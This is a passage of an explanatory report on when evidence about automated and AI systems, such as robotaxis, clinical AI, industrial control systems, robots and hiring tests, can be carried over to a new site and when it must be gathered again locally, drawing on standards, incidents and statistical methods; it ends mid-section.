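Robotaxis that rarely crash can still block a street or break a traffic law. Several such failures have come to light in particular cities, although the fault was usually in software that Waymo uses everywhere.

In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus at least 19 times. A video from Atlanta had already prompted a federal inquiry into the same behaviour. Waymo changed its software and in December issued a fleet-wide recall in the form of a software update. The district then reported more cases, and federal accident investigators opened their own inquiry in January 2026.

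A test with a borrowed school bus before the launch might have exposed the fault, but could easily have missed it. A car that goes wrong in one encounter out of 50 has about a two-thirds chance of behaving correctly in 20 staged encounters in a row. Austin found the pattern because its buses carry cameras and someone at the district reviewed the footage. The fix went to every city, but only local monitoring could show that it had not fully worked.

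On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across a large part of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. The software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies came too slowly. A judge at the CPUC later questioned Waymo about the failures.

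An ordinary local test would almost certainly have missed this fault, because a remote worker responds promptly when one car meets a dark signal. The fault appeared only when hundreds of cars needed help at once. A drill simulating a citywide outage, similar to the stress test that the MHRA recommends to hospitals, would have exposed it. Waymo could have run that drill anywhere, and its remedy also went to the whole fleet: software that recognises a wide power cut and makes the cars hesitate less. Each city still needs to know how many remote staff would be available during a power cut there.

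Floods depend more on the place. Waymo's California operating envelope includes "all rain", and the only road condition it excludes is widespread snow or ice. But drainage affects whether a road stays passable in heavy rain, and some roads flood in the same dip every year. Supervised driving in a dry month would not reveal these dips, though a city engineer could map them in an afternoon. Unlike that map, better detection of deep water would help in every city.

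The season can limit what a test covers. Waymo announced driverless tests in Denver in July and opened the service to the public there in early September, so the last stage before launch took place in summer. Earlier supervised driving could have included snow, and the company can keep its cars off the road in bad weather. But a summer test in Denver provides little more evidence about driving on ice than a test in Phoenix, so the claim about winter driving needs separate support.

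Construction zones exist in every city and change from week to week, so a local test before launch would soon be out of date. It might still have caught a general weakness, since Waymo's cars entered such zones several times. According to Curry, the company recalled almost its entire fleet and stopped motorway service while it dealt with the problem. The cars needed a fix to the shared software and regular local updates on where the roadworks were.

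Emergency scenes are the easiest of these problems to test locally. In July 2026, federal regulators were still trying to stop robotaxis from getting in the way of emergency crews, according to Axios. A fire department can close a street, lay out hoses and check whether the car stays back and whether anyone answers the company's phone. NACTO reports that police and fire crews can confirm or discredit a company's stated emergency procedures, and warns that training those crews will become unmanageable as more companies arrive with different procedures. California now requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. When an official marks an area as closed, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. These rules apply statewide, but each city needs its own drill to find out whether the people who must call the company have the correct number.

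### Who should decide?

The industry's case against local rules is strongest where the rules affect the technology. A bill in New Jersey would require cameras and at least two other kinds of sensor, which would in effect ban Tesla's camera-only robotaxis. If a neighboring state required a different set of sensors, a company would have to build different cars for trips that cross the border. Waymo made a similar argument in San Diego, reminding the CPUC that the commission had already refused to give cities a veto because it would create a patchwork of local regulations.

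Local vetoes also let cities block robotaxis for reasons that have little to do with safety. One of the two protests in San Diego came from a committee that represents the taxi trade. If Waymo's injury figures are roughly right, a city that keeps the cars out to protect taxi drivers will probably have more road injuries. Disability groups and Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported the California expansion partly for such reasons.

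Cities reply that they bear the consequences, since a stalled car holds up their buses and fire engines and their staff have to deal with it. NACTO notes that most cities pay for this work from general funds and take people off other projects to do it. Yet San Francisco, where Waymo has been allowed to charge for driverless rides since 2023, has to raise its safety concerns with the state in documents such as *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). California requires a company to tell local authorities which roads it will use and when it will start, but gives them no power to object.

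Both sides have a point, and they are partly arguing about different things. Checking how well a car detects pedestrians is mostly the same task in every city, so it would be wasteful for hundreds of councils to do it separately. But a state office can't work out on its own which roads flood, where the trolley tracks run or how the fire department closes a street. A state could keep control of the permit and still let each city run an emergency drill, point out hazardous roads and receive data on local crashes and stoppages.

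If a state takes this power away from its cities, it should do the local checking itself. California has begun to, but the company supplies the 25,000 miles the state requires, and few of them have to be in any particular city. Texas doesn't test the cars in Austin or let Austin require a test, so only the company that wants to launch there checks them in the city beforehand.

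## What does industry test again on site, and what does it accept from the factory?

A robotaxi company does most of its own checking in each new city. A company that buys a control system for a chemical plant can send engineers to watch the vendor's tests, then run more tests at the plant. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Automation systems in the process industry* (IEC 62381:2024) is the standard for dividing this work in industries such as chemicals, water treatment, paper and cement. The commission notes that without it, owners, buyers and vendors have long discussions about who is responsible for what.

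### From the vendor's workshop to the real process

Suppose a plant orders a control system that must close a feed valve when a reactor reaches 90°C. The table shows the four tests and two stages of commissioning that the system goes through. Commissioning is the trial operation before production. IEC defines it but leaves the details to other documents.

| Stage | Where | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
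| Factory acceptance test (FAT) | Usually the vendor's premises | The controller orders the valve to close when engineers feed it a simulated reading of 90°C |
| Factory integration test (FIT), optional | The vendor's premises | The controller works with other units, such as the one that runs the pumps |
| Site acceptance test (SAT) | The plant | Installers have mounted, wired and powered the system according to the specification and instructions |
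| Site integration test (SIT) | The plant | All the units work together after installation |
| Cold commissioning | The plant | The valve stops a flow of water or another harmless substance |
| Hot commissioning | The plant | The valve stops the real chemicals, before the first production run |

The vendor's engineers usually run the factory test while the buyer's engineers watch. At the plant, the installation contractor joins them, along with the staff who will operate and maintain the system. The buyer may be an engineering firm building the plant for someone else, so IEC treats the buyer and the owner as separate parties.

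Testers record each problem on a punch list, along with the corrective action, the party responsible and the date of completion. For example, the vendor corrects an alarm label that names the wrong pump, and the installer replaces a damaged cable. Some corrections can wait until after the factory test, and the list keeps them from being forgotten once the equipment ships. Hospitals could easily keep a similar list for AI systems. When a system misreads a local code for a blood test, someone has to decide whether the vendor or the hospital's IT staff will fix it.

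IEC's checklists show how testing is divided between the factory and the site. The factory list has 18 headings besides documentation, while the site acceptance list has 11. Only the factory list has headings for alarms and for starting, stopping and restarting the system. Both lists include wiring and the application program, so the site test repeats some work. Its main purpose, though, is to show that the installation is correct. Technicians also run separate "loop checks" of the path between each instrument or valve and the controller.

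This division suits conventional logic. A program that closes the valve at 90°C in the workshop will do so at the plant if it receives the correct reading and its command reaches the right valve. Factory engineers can also simulate a broken sensor or a reading of 200°C, which would be dangerous to create in a real reactor. But they can't test the plant's wiring, because it isn't installed yet. A system that passed every factory test can still fail if an electrician connects the controller to the wrong valve.

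### Safety systems and the value of past service

Many plants have a safety instrumented system, a second system that acts only when the ordinary controls fail. It might have its own temperature sensor and valve, and cut off the feed at 100°C. A plant can use IEC 62381 for basic checks of such a system, but validation falls under a stricter standard, IEC 61511.

Under IEC 61511, the plant must inspect and test the installed system against its written safety requirements before the hazard is present. In this example, engineers would check that the sensor, logic and valve work together, that the valve closes fast enough, and that the system goes to a safe state if the power fails. These tests would be needed even if each part had a good certificate, because a sound valve may still close too slowly for this reactor.

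The same standard lets a plant choose a device based on its "prior use", but the user has to document the assessment, so a vendor's assurance is not enough. The evidence must identify the device precisely, take account of the manufacturer's quality controls, and include enough experience in a similar operating environment. That environment covers temperature, vibration, the chemicals that touch the device and how the plant maintains it. Ten years of good service in clean water would be weak evidence for a sensor that will sit in hot slurry.

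The navigation units on Ariane 5 would have failed this condition because their good record came from a rocket with a different flight path. A sepsis alarm used in hundreds of hospitals would also fail it, unless the vendor could show how well the alarm worked there and how similar those hospitals were to the new one.

### A new gripper on an old robot

A robot's manufacturer can test the arm, but the danger to a worker also depends on what the arm holds and how it moves. The robot safety standard ISO 10218 therefore has one part for manufacturers and another for the integrators who build arms into working systems, as Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains. The second part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers robot cells and "applications". An application includes the gripper or other tool, the program, the intended use and the workpieces,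 according to Servo Dynamics' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*.

The 2025 revision also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", according to the automation supplier IDEC. The change matters because whether an arm is safe to work beside depends on its use. An arm that is harmless while carrying a foam block may cut someone while carrying sheet metal.

When a design relies on limiting contact force, the integrator measures that force in the actual cell. ISO (2023) sets out methods for measuring the force and pressure when a robot touches a person. COVR's *Test Gripper for Limiting Physical Interaction Energy* (2021), a protocol from a European research project, uses an instrument that imitates the mechanical behaviour of the relevant part of the body. The integrator first does a risk assessment to find where contact could happen, then tests those situations.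 A hand trapped against a table is a different case from one knocked aside in open space.

According to the gripper manufacturer Robotiq, the force limit for a trapped hand or finger is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. The annex containing this figure is not strictly binding, but Robotiq reports that the industry treats it as a benchmark. The company also warns that a gripper's maximum grip force cannot be used for this validation, so a plant can't just copy a number from the data sheet.

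Suppose a robot places metal parts in a tray beside a worker, and the plant replaces the robot's padded gripper with a heavier one that has a narrow metal edge. The figures below are invented.

| Set-up | Force on a trapped hand | Contact area | Average pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old gripper | 110 N | 5 cm² | 22 N/cm² |
| New gripper, same speed | 155 N | 0.5 cm² | 310 N/cm² |
| New gripper, slower | 130 N | 0.5 cm² | 260 N/cm² |
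| New gripper, slower, with a wider rounded edge | 130 N | 2 cm² | 65 N/cm² |

At the old speed, the new gripper exceeds the force limit. Slowing the arm reduces the force to 130 newtons, but the narrow edge still concentrates it on a small patch of skin. An earlier ISO specification, ISO/TS 15066, allowed only about 200 N/cm² on the back of the hand, and the gripper would exceed that even at the slower speed. A wider edge solves the problem, but the robot is slower than before.

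The arm's electronics have not changed, so the manufacturer's tests of them still hold. The plant has to measure again wherever the gripper could trap or strike someone. It should also recheck the arm's stopping distance, because a heavier load can lengthen it.

### How medicine factories use a supplier's tests

Makers of medicines in the European Union follow European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), which divides the testing of equipment into three main stages after delivery. Take a machine that presses powder into tablets:

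- In installation qualification, staff check the machine against its drawings, calibrate its instruments and confirm what its parts are made of.
- In operational qualification, they run it at its upper and lower limits, or under other "worst case" conditions.
- In performance qualification, they run it under normal operating conditions with the factory's own powder, or a substitute that they have shown behaves the same way.

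The last stage can expose a problem the supplier had no chance to see. For example, a press that works well with the supplier's test powder may jam with a stickier one.

The site doesn't have to repeat everything the supplier did. It can rely on document reviews and some tests from the factory acceptance stage if it can show that transport and installation do not affect the function in question. It can also use data from outside its own programme if it justifies the choice and has adequate assurance that the data were collected under proper controls. If the supplier provides the test plan, site staff must confirm that it is suitable before approving it. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, describes using acceptance test data to support qualification, with suitable controls, as current best practice.

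These rules sensibly let the factory skip a test only if it gives a reason. They are harder to apply to AI. Installation connects a model to new cameras, records and people, which can change its accuracy a great deal, even though copying it to a new computer does not damage it the way a bumpy journey might damage a scale. A hospital that applied the European rule to Google's mammography system could accept the vendor's evidence that the software runs as designed, but would have no grounds for assuming that the old threshold still suited its patients.

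After qualifying the equipment, the manufacturer has to show that the whole process makes good medicine consistently. Under the traditional approach, the European Commission generally accepts three consecutive batches as a minimum. If one batch in ten were faulty, three in a row would still pass 73% of the time, so the manufacturer must justify the number it chooses and keep monitoring quality throughout the product's life. It can test fewer batches when it moves a product to another site, if it has the earlier validation available and tests suitable extremes, such as the largest and smallest batch sizes.

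The Commission no longer accepts purely retrospective validation, in which a company relies on past production to show that a process works. It allows a company to finish validation during routine production only in exceptional circumstances, when doing so strongly benefits patients. Hospitals face no comparable rule when they switch on an alarm before measuring how well it works.

### Draft rules for AI in medicine factories

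European regulators published a draft annex on AI in July 2025. *Annex 22*, the version from PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, would apply when an AI model directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It is still a draft. The European Medicines Agency had received about 1,300 comments on it (EMA, 2026), and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) give early 2027 as the expected publication date.

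Before a manufacturer ran acceptance tests on a camera system that looks for cracks in glass vials, an expert in the process would have to describe the model's purpose and the full range of images it will process, including rare ones. The manufacturer would then require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors catch 90% of cracked vials, the model must catch at least 90%. The manufacturer therefore has to measure its inspectors' performance first. Many hospitals have never done this for the judgements that an AI system is meant to improve.

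The demands on test data are the most detailed part of the draft:

- The data must represent the whole intended use, with enough cases in each subgroup to give reliable figures. Subgroups can include the site, the equipment and the type or severity of a defect.
- The labels must be correct to a very high degree. Several experts might check each vial independently, for example, or a laboratory might test it.
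- The developers must not have used the test data to build the model. If the data come from a larger pool, the people who train the model must never have had access to the test portion.
- The manufacturer must document and justify any case that it removes, and any failure to use all the data.

The manufacturer may buy a model that a supplier has already tested, but it must have and review the documentation. It could hardly do so if the vendor kept its results as confidential as the Michigan researchers found them to be in the hospital AI market. The draft does not require a new test at every factory, but a supplier's test images would be hard to defend as representative if they all came from one type of camera and the factory used another.

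The manufacturer must also consider whether to test again when the model, the surrounding system or the process changes, and must justify any decision not to. It must watch for changes in the input data and in conditions such as lighting. Under a rule like this, the update to the Scottish mammography machines would have prompted someone to ask how it might affect the AI.

For critical uses, the PIC/S draft would allow only models that stay fixed during use and give the same output for the same input. This would exclude generative AI, such as large language models. The restriction may change. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reassessing it and held a workshop in summer 2026 to ask experts about guardrails and other controls.

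Lifting the exclusion would leave other obstacles. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that nobody can easily prove that test data are independent when a language model's training data are unknown. A factory can avoid much of this problem by collecting its test cases after the vendor has finished training, which the draft already allows. If the vendor later releases a new version, the factory will need to know whether the new version's training data include its old test cases.

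### Where control systems went wrong

Acceptance tests compare a system with its specification, so a system built to a flawed specification can still pass. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, examined incidents involving control systems and identified the main cause of each. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the results as percentages of 34 incidents, which correspond to the counts below.

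| Where the main cause arose | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

Factory tests are well suited to finding mistakes in design and implementation, and site tests to finding mistakes in installation. Those mistakes account for only seven of the 34 incidents. A system with an inadequate specification can pass both tests, as Ariane 5's navigation units might have done. Tests before start-up also can't find faults that are introduced later.

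Installation caused only 6% of the incidents, perhaps partly because site tests had already caught most installation faults. The study counted only the failures that got through, so to judge whether the tests are worthwhile, one would also need to know how many defects ended up on punch lists.

The analysis also covers only 34 incidents, too few for precise percentages, and incidents that a safety regulator chooses to study may not be typical. It dates from 1995, and the 2003 edition of HSE's *Out of control* kept it unchanged. HSE maintained that the lessons still applied despite substantial advances in technology. That is plausible for specifications, since better hardware does not help a buyer who has asked for the wrong thing. But the percentages are a poor guide to how today's AI systems fail.

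### What is different about a learned model

The IEC's acceptance standard excludes advanced process control, which includes some of the software that most resembles AI. This software uses a model of the process to predict what will happen and adjusts several controls at once. It need not involve machine learning, but it is similarly hard to test, because it has to make good decisions across many conditions and a technician can't confirm that by working through a list of inputs and expected outputs.

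The reactor valve's rule fits in one sentence, and testers can check whether the controller follows it with a few readings on either side of 90°C. Developers use machine learning to detect cracked vials largely because nobody can write an equally complete rule for what a cracked vial looks like in every photograph. A buyer can still specify the task, the conditions and a pass mark, such as catching 95% of cracked vials while rejecting no more than 1% of good ones. But testers then need many vials, and the result depends on which ones they choose.

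The division of testing between factory and site also becomes less clear. The vendor can test the valve's logic anywhere because the temperature signal means the same thing everywhere, but the vial inspector's decisions depend on the plant's lighting, glass and camera angle. A site test that checked only the wiring and the software version would pass a system that runs perfectly but misses half the cracks. The site test therefore has to include some measurement of accuracy, which IEC's site acceptance test was not designed to provide.

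Punch lists also work less well for AI models. A vendor can correct a mislabelled pump without disturbing the other alarms, but a model that misses a certain kind of crack may need retraining, which can change its decisions about vials it used to classify correctly. Closing one item may therefore require repeating the whole accuracy test, and the vendor and the plant should agree in advance on who pays for that.

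Some of the local work can still happen before delivery. The plant can photograph a few thousand of its own vials, good and cracked, and have the vendor run the factory test on those pictures. The plant would then learn of a poor result while the developers are on hand and before the production line depends on the system. It should withhold a second set of pictures from the vendor and use them for its own test after installation.

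## Which evidence can be carried over, and which must be gathered again?

A European medicine factory may rely on a supplier's test if it can explain why moving the machine would not change the result. Deployers in other fields can ask for the same explanation for each type of evidence. The table summarises which evidence careful organisations accept from elsewhere and which they gather again. Its last row is an inference from how the systems are built.

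| Evidence | Clinical AI | Robotaxis | Industrial automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and hardware tests | Accept the vendor's tests; check that the software runs locally | Accept one set for the whole fleet; repeat for a new vehicle model | Accept the factory test; repeat part of it after installation |
| Accuracy on cases | Use other hospitals' results to choose a product; measure again on local patients | Accept driving skill shown in other cities; repeat supervised driving in the new one | Accept the logic of a conventional controller; test a learned model on the plant's own cases |
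| Rare-event record | Rely on pooled cases, since one hospital has few | Rely on injury rates from other cities; compare them with local human drivers | Accept a safety device's past service only from a similar environment |
| Human response | Repeat, starting with one ward | Repeat drills with local emergency crews | Repeat with the plant's own operators |
| Integration | Repeat in a silent trial | Map the streets and check local support again | Repeat wiring checks and joint tests on site |
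| Security | Accept tests of the software; check the hospital's network and access rights | Accept tests of the shared software; check local depots | Accept tests of components; check the plant's network |

Software can be copied exactly, so a test of the code means much the same at every site. Evidence about nurses, wiring and fire crews is hard to carry over because they differ from site to site. Accuracy and rare-event records depend on both the system and the site. A deployer can often carry over part of that evidence with some arithmetic, as long as it can defend the underlying assumption.

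### Recombining results from subgroups

Suppose a vendor's sepsis alarm catches 65% of the cases in patients under 80 and 40% of those in older patients. One in five of the vendor's sepsis patients was 80 or over, so the alarm caught 60% overall. At a hospital where half the sepsis patients are that old, the expected figure is:

(0.5 × 65%) + (0.5 × 40%) = 52.5%

Statisticians call this reweighting. The hospital multiplies the old result for each group by that group's share of its own patients, then adds up the products. The shares must be calculated among the patients the measure covers. For sensitivity, those are the patients who have sepsis, and their ages may differ from the ages of everyone the hospital admits. Reweighting doesn't work for an AUROC, which also compares patients from different groups.

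*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) applies the same idea to a developer's existing test cases when they do not match the expected conditions of use. The tester sorts the cases into classes and weights each class by how often the system is expected to encounter it in operation. This avoids repeating old tests, but it can't add information. If a class contains only six cases and will make up a tenth of future use, those six cases carry a tenth of the weight in the result.

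Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when reweighting is legitimate. They were writing about the effects of treatments, but the logic also applies to the performance of an AI system. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and measure a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. The "transport formula" for New York is:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over every age group z

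The asterisk marks New York, y is the outcome, and do(x) means that the researchers assigned the treatment instead of letting people choose it. The formula multiplies the Los Angeles result for each age group by the share of New Yorkers in that group. This is correct only if people of the same age respond alike in both cities.

That is plausible for age but not for every way of grouping people. Pearl and Bareinboim next suppose that the researchers recorded language skill instead of age. Skill has no effect on the treatment, but it tends to go with age, which nobody measured. Skill levels in New York differ from those in Los Angeles. If New Yorkers are older, the researchers need to adjust the result. If they are the same age but learned the language earlier in life, the Los Angeles average already holds and adjusting it would make it wrong. The recorded data could look identical in both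 cases.

Reweighting a vendor's error rates to match a new hospital's patients can give the wrong answer. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of patients who have had no lactate test and 15% of those who have had one. The vendor's hospital tests 20% of its patients, so the overall error rate there is 7%. A second hospital tests 60%, so reweighting predicts an error rate of 11%. That is about right if the second hospital tests more because its patients are sicker. But if its patients are no different from the vendor's, and it tests more only because its policy is to test everyone with a fever, the error rate will stay at 7%, provided the model doesn't use the test as an input. A statistician can't tell which is true from the two hospitals' records alone, but someone who knows the second hospital's testing policy can.

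The weights also change if the system itself affects who is in each group. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the groups are levels of a biological marker that the treatment alters, so the city-wide shares are the wrong weights. A hospital would make this mistake if it grouped patients by how often nurses take their temperature, since an alarm may prompt nurses to take it more often.

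Pearl and Bareinboim propose drawing a diagram of what causes what and marking every mechanism that might differ between the two places. Leaving a mechanism unmarked assumes that it is the same in both, and someone has to defend that assumption. If every mechanism is marked, nothing carries over. A vendor and a hospital could draw such a diagram in an afternoon, and they would probably learn more from arguing over where the marks go than from a more precise accuracy score.

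### A limit when only the total is available

Vendors often publish one overall failure rate without a breakdown by condition. A deployer can still work out how bad things could get, provided that the system fails as often in each condition as it did before:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate × largest value of (new share ÷ old share)

A condition's "share" is the proportion of use that takes place in it. Suppose snow made up 0.1% of a robotaxi fleet's past miles and will make up 10% in a new city. Snow's share will be 100 times as large, so the failure rate could be up to 100 times as high.

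The limit is that high because every past crash might have happened in snow. If the fleet had one crash per million miles, and only 1,000 of those miles were in snow, the rate in snow could have been one crash per 1,000 miles. In the new city, a million miles would include 100,000 in snow and therefore 100 crashes. If snow had nothing to do with the crashes, the rate would not change. A city should ask the company to look up the weather at each crash so that it can replace this wide range with a proper estimate.

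If the old share is zero, the ratio has no upper limit, and neither does the result of the formula. A car could have a perfect record in Phoenix and still crash every time it meets black ice. Barring the system from the new condition solves this problem without new evidence, as Waymo does in California by excluding widespread snow and ice. Ariane 5 could not be restricted this way, because it had to fly at speeds that Ariane 4 never reached.

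Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, deal with systems that have passed every test. Their main example is the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Before Britain's Sizewell B power station could rely on such software, testers put it through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of no more than one failure per 1,000. A run without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero, but it does give an upper limit:

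upper limit = ln(1/α) ÷ number of tests

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so 3,000 tests without a failure support a limit of one failure in 1,000 cases. The international standard for such tests, IEC 61508, assumes that the mix of test cases matches the mix in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo show that when the mixes differ, the limit is multiplied by at most the largest ratio of any case type's share in operation to its share in the tests.

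In their worked example, only six of the 3,000 tests cover the rarest of five types of emergency. They then suppose that this type grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of real emergencies.

| Situation | Upper limit on failures per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| Real emergencies match the tests | 1.0 |
| The rare type rises to 10.2% | 40 |
| The same rise, after 300 extra tests of the rare type | 2.2 |
| The same rise, after 300 extra tests of every type | 1.0 |

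The simple ratio gives a 51-fold rise and an exact calculation gives 40, so 3,000 tests on the wrong mix are about as informative as 60 to 75 on the right one. But adding a tenth more tests, all of the rare type, removes most of the problem. This strongly supports targeted local testing. A deployer whose conditions differ in one known way can keep the vendor's record and focus its own testing on that difference.

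The calculation depends on how finely someone divides the conditions. If "snow" meant a light dusting in the old city and packed ice in the new one, the failure rate in "snow" would change. The ratio would look reassuring even though exposure to ice had gone from nothing to a great deal.

### A range for the next site

With results from many sites, a deployer can estimate how a model will perform at a new one without knowing why the sites differ. Suppose a model's average AUROC across many hospitals is 0.80, and its true value varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.05. About 95% of hospitals lie within two standard deviations of the average, so the AUROC at a new hospital will probably fall between 0.70 and 0.90, a range called a prediction interval.

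A confidence interval for the average shows how precisely the average is known, not how much results vary between hospitals. With 100 hospitals in the study, the average would be known to within about 0.01 either way, and a vendor could truthfully report "0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.81)". A buyer might take this as a promise about its own site, but the next hospital could still be anywhere between 0.70 and 0.90. Adding more hospitals to the study would make the average more precise without narrowing that range much. With fewer hospitals, the range is wider because both the average and the variation between hospitals are less certain. With ten, a common method gives about 0.68 to 0.92.

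A hospital can use the interval to decide whether to run a local study. An AUROC of 0.75 is one standard deviation below the average, so if a hospital would reject any model below 0.75, there is about a one-in-six chance that it would have to reject this one. Whether that risk justifies a local study depends on how much harm a weak model would do there. If the hospital would accept anything above 0.65, it has little reason to measure the AUROC again.

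The deployer may still have to check other measures. Van Calster and colleagues report that calibration usually varies more between places and over time than the ability to rank patients does. The interval also assumes that the new site resembles those in the study, so an average over 30 university hospitals is a poor basis for a prediction about a rural clinic.

### Why local records without outcomes are not enough

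Local inputs are easy to collect. A hospital can pull thousands of old X-rays from its archive in a day, but confirming what was wrong with each patient may take months. Comparing the X-rays with the vendor's would be quicker, but a close resemblance may not be enough to show that the model is safe.

Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a result that shows what is missing from this comparison. In simplified form:

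error at the new site ≤ error at the old site + difference between the inputs + λ

The vendor can supply the error at the old site. Two models of the same type may disagree with each other more often at one site than at the other. The difference between the inputs is the largest such gap for any pair of models of that type, and analysts can estimate it without any diagnoses. The last term, λ (lambda), is the lowest combined error that any one model of that type could achieve at both sites. It is small if the same rule works well in both places, and analysts need outcomes from the new site to measure it.

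An extreme case shows why λ matters. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals have a certain code in their records. At the first hospital, everyone with the code has sepsis and nobody else does. At the second, the code means that a doctor has ruled sepsis out, and everyone without it has sepsis. The inputs match perfectly, so the middle term is zero, but a model that makes no mistakes at the first hospital is wrong about every patient at the second. No model can do well at both, and λ is 100%.

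Real hospitals are less extreme, and sometimes there is good reason to think λ is small. For example, a broken hip looks much the same on an X-ray in Leeds as in Boston. Hospital readmissions are different because they depend on how each place delivers care. Records without outcomes can't show which of these two kinds of task a model has.

They are still useful because they supply the shares for reweighting when the measure covers all patients, and they can reveal a type of case that the vendor never tested. But a large difference is only a warning, because the formula gives an upper limit and the model may handle the new inputs well.

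### When local studies mislead

The best evidence against routine local validation comes from job testing. Employers have long used tests of reasoning or skill to choose staff. Psychologists judge a test by its validity, the correlation between scores and later performance at work. Studies of the same test at different companies found very different validities. For more than 50 years, most psychologists in the field believed that validity depended on unknown features of each workplace, so each employer needed its own study.

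In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that much of the variation in how well a hiring test seemed to work at different companies was due to chance. The studies were so small that chance alone could make a test look excellent at one company and useless at the next. If the true correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.20 everywhere and each company studies 70 employees, most of the measured correlations will fall between about −0.03 and 0.43. A standard significance test would miss the relationship at roughly three in five companies, and each of those companies might throw out a hiring test that works.

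Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993), in *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods*, describe a check on the argument that workplaces really differ. If they do, repeated studies at one workplace should agree with each other. In two investigations, results from the same workplace varied about as much as results from different workplaces usually do, and chance explained all of the variation.

The same paper reanalysed a large set of earlier studies with better statistical methods. The share of variation that chance and other flaws could explain rose from 70% to 82%, and the estimated standard deviation of true validity fell from 0.150 to 0.106. Schmidt and colleagues think the true standard deviation is close to zero, because they identified six more sources of error that they could not correct for. That is a reasonable guess, but it goes beyond their results, which still showed some real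 variation between workplaces.

Later work has weakened the stronger version of their claim. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain that earlier researchers inflated average validity through a faulty correction. Employers see job performance only for the people they hire. If they hired those people for their high test scores, the scores are bunched together and the correlation between scores and performance looks too weak, so researchers adjust it upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the employer had usually chosen in some other way. Their scores were hardly bunched, so the adjustment was far too large.

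Without the statistical correction, the average validity of general reasoning tests drops from 0.51 to 0.31, and a more recent estimate is 0.23. Critics object that Sackett's team went too far by removing most of the corrections. But some practitioners were relieved, because their own local studies had never matched the high published figures and they had wondered what they were doing wrong. It seems that many small local studies had pointed to a real error in the pooled evidence.

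Sackett and colleagues also find that validity varies considerably between settings. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, have the highest average validity at 0.42, but the standard deviation is 0.19, so validity would be below 0.18 in about one setting in ten. Questionnaires about applicants' past experience, scored by which answers have predicted success, have a lower average validity of 0.38 but vary much less. Their validity would be below 0.26 in about one setting in ten, so a cautious employer might sensibly prefer them.

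For AI, Schmidt and Hunter's warning applies mainly to small tests. Chance explains little of the variation in Epic's sepsis alarm, but it could easily explain a poor result at a hospital with 40 cases. Such a hospital should combine its own result with the pooled evidence instead of choosing between them. A standard formula for the weight on the local result is:

weight = (variation between sites)² ÷ [(variation between sites)² + (standard error of the local result)²]

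The model has an average AUROC of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between sites. If a local test gives 0.70 with a standard error of 0.05, the two sources get equal weight and the best estimate is 0.75. If the local test is much larger, with a standard error of 0.02, the estimate falls to about 0.71. If it is tiny, with a standard error of 0.10, the estimate is 0.78 and the hospital has learned very little from the test.

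### Borrowing a study under American employment law

American regulators had to decide when an employer could rely on someone else's validity study. Their rules are in EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal bodies adopted together. The guidelines require evidence of validity when a hiring test has an adverse impact on people of one race, sex or ethnic group, usually meaning that their selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. An employer may borrow a study that correlates scores with job performance if it meets three conditions:

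- The study clearly shows that the test is valid.
- People in the two jobs do substantially the same main tasks, and an analysis of both jobs confirms it.
- The study checks fairness for each race, sex and ethnic group that makes up a significant part of the employer's labour market. An employer that can't feasibly check this itself may use a study without it for the time being.

Even then, the employer cannot rely on the study if some other difference is likely to affect validity significantly. It must then run its own study or find another lawful way to justify or change the test. The guidelines encourage joint studies, which spare each employer a separate one unless such a difference applies to it. An employer can keep using a test while it gathers missing evidence only if it already has substantial evidence and a study under way.

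The guidelines rule out a test's reputation, promotional literature, testimonials and figures on how many employers use it as evidence. The three conditions apply well to AI. A hospital buying a sepsis alarm would need a sound study of the alarm, a comparison of how staff use it at the study site and at the hospital, and results for the main groups of patients the hospital treats. The comparison of use is most often missing from AI evidence, although it requires no patient data.

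The guidelines may be withdrawn. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC also plans to rescind them. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the legal opinion does not itself change the law and that employers can still face claims. The dispute is over whether an employer should be liable for unequal results it did not intend. It does not affect whether a study of one job is good evidence about another, and OPM kept its own requirement that hiring methods be job-related and based on sound job analysis.

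### Deciding what to test again

A deployer can put five questions to each piece of evidence:

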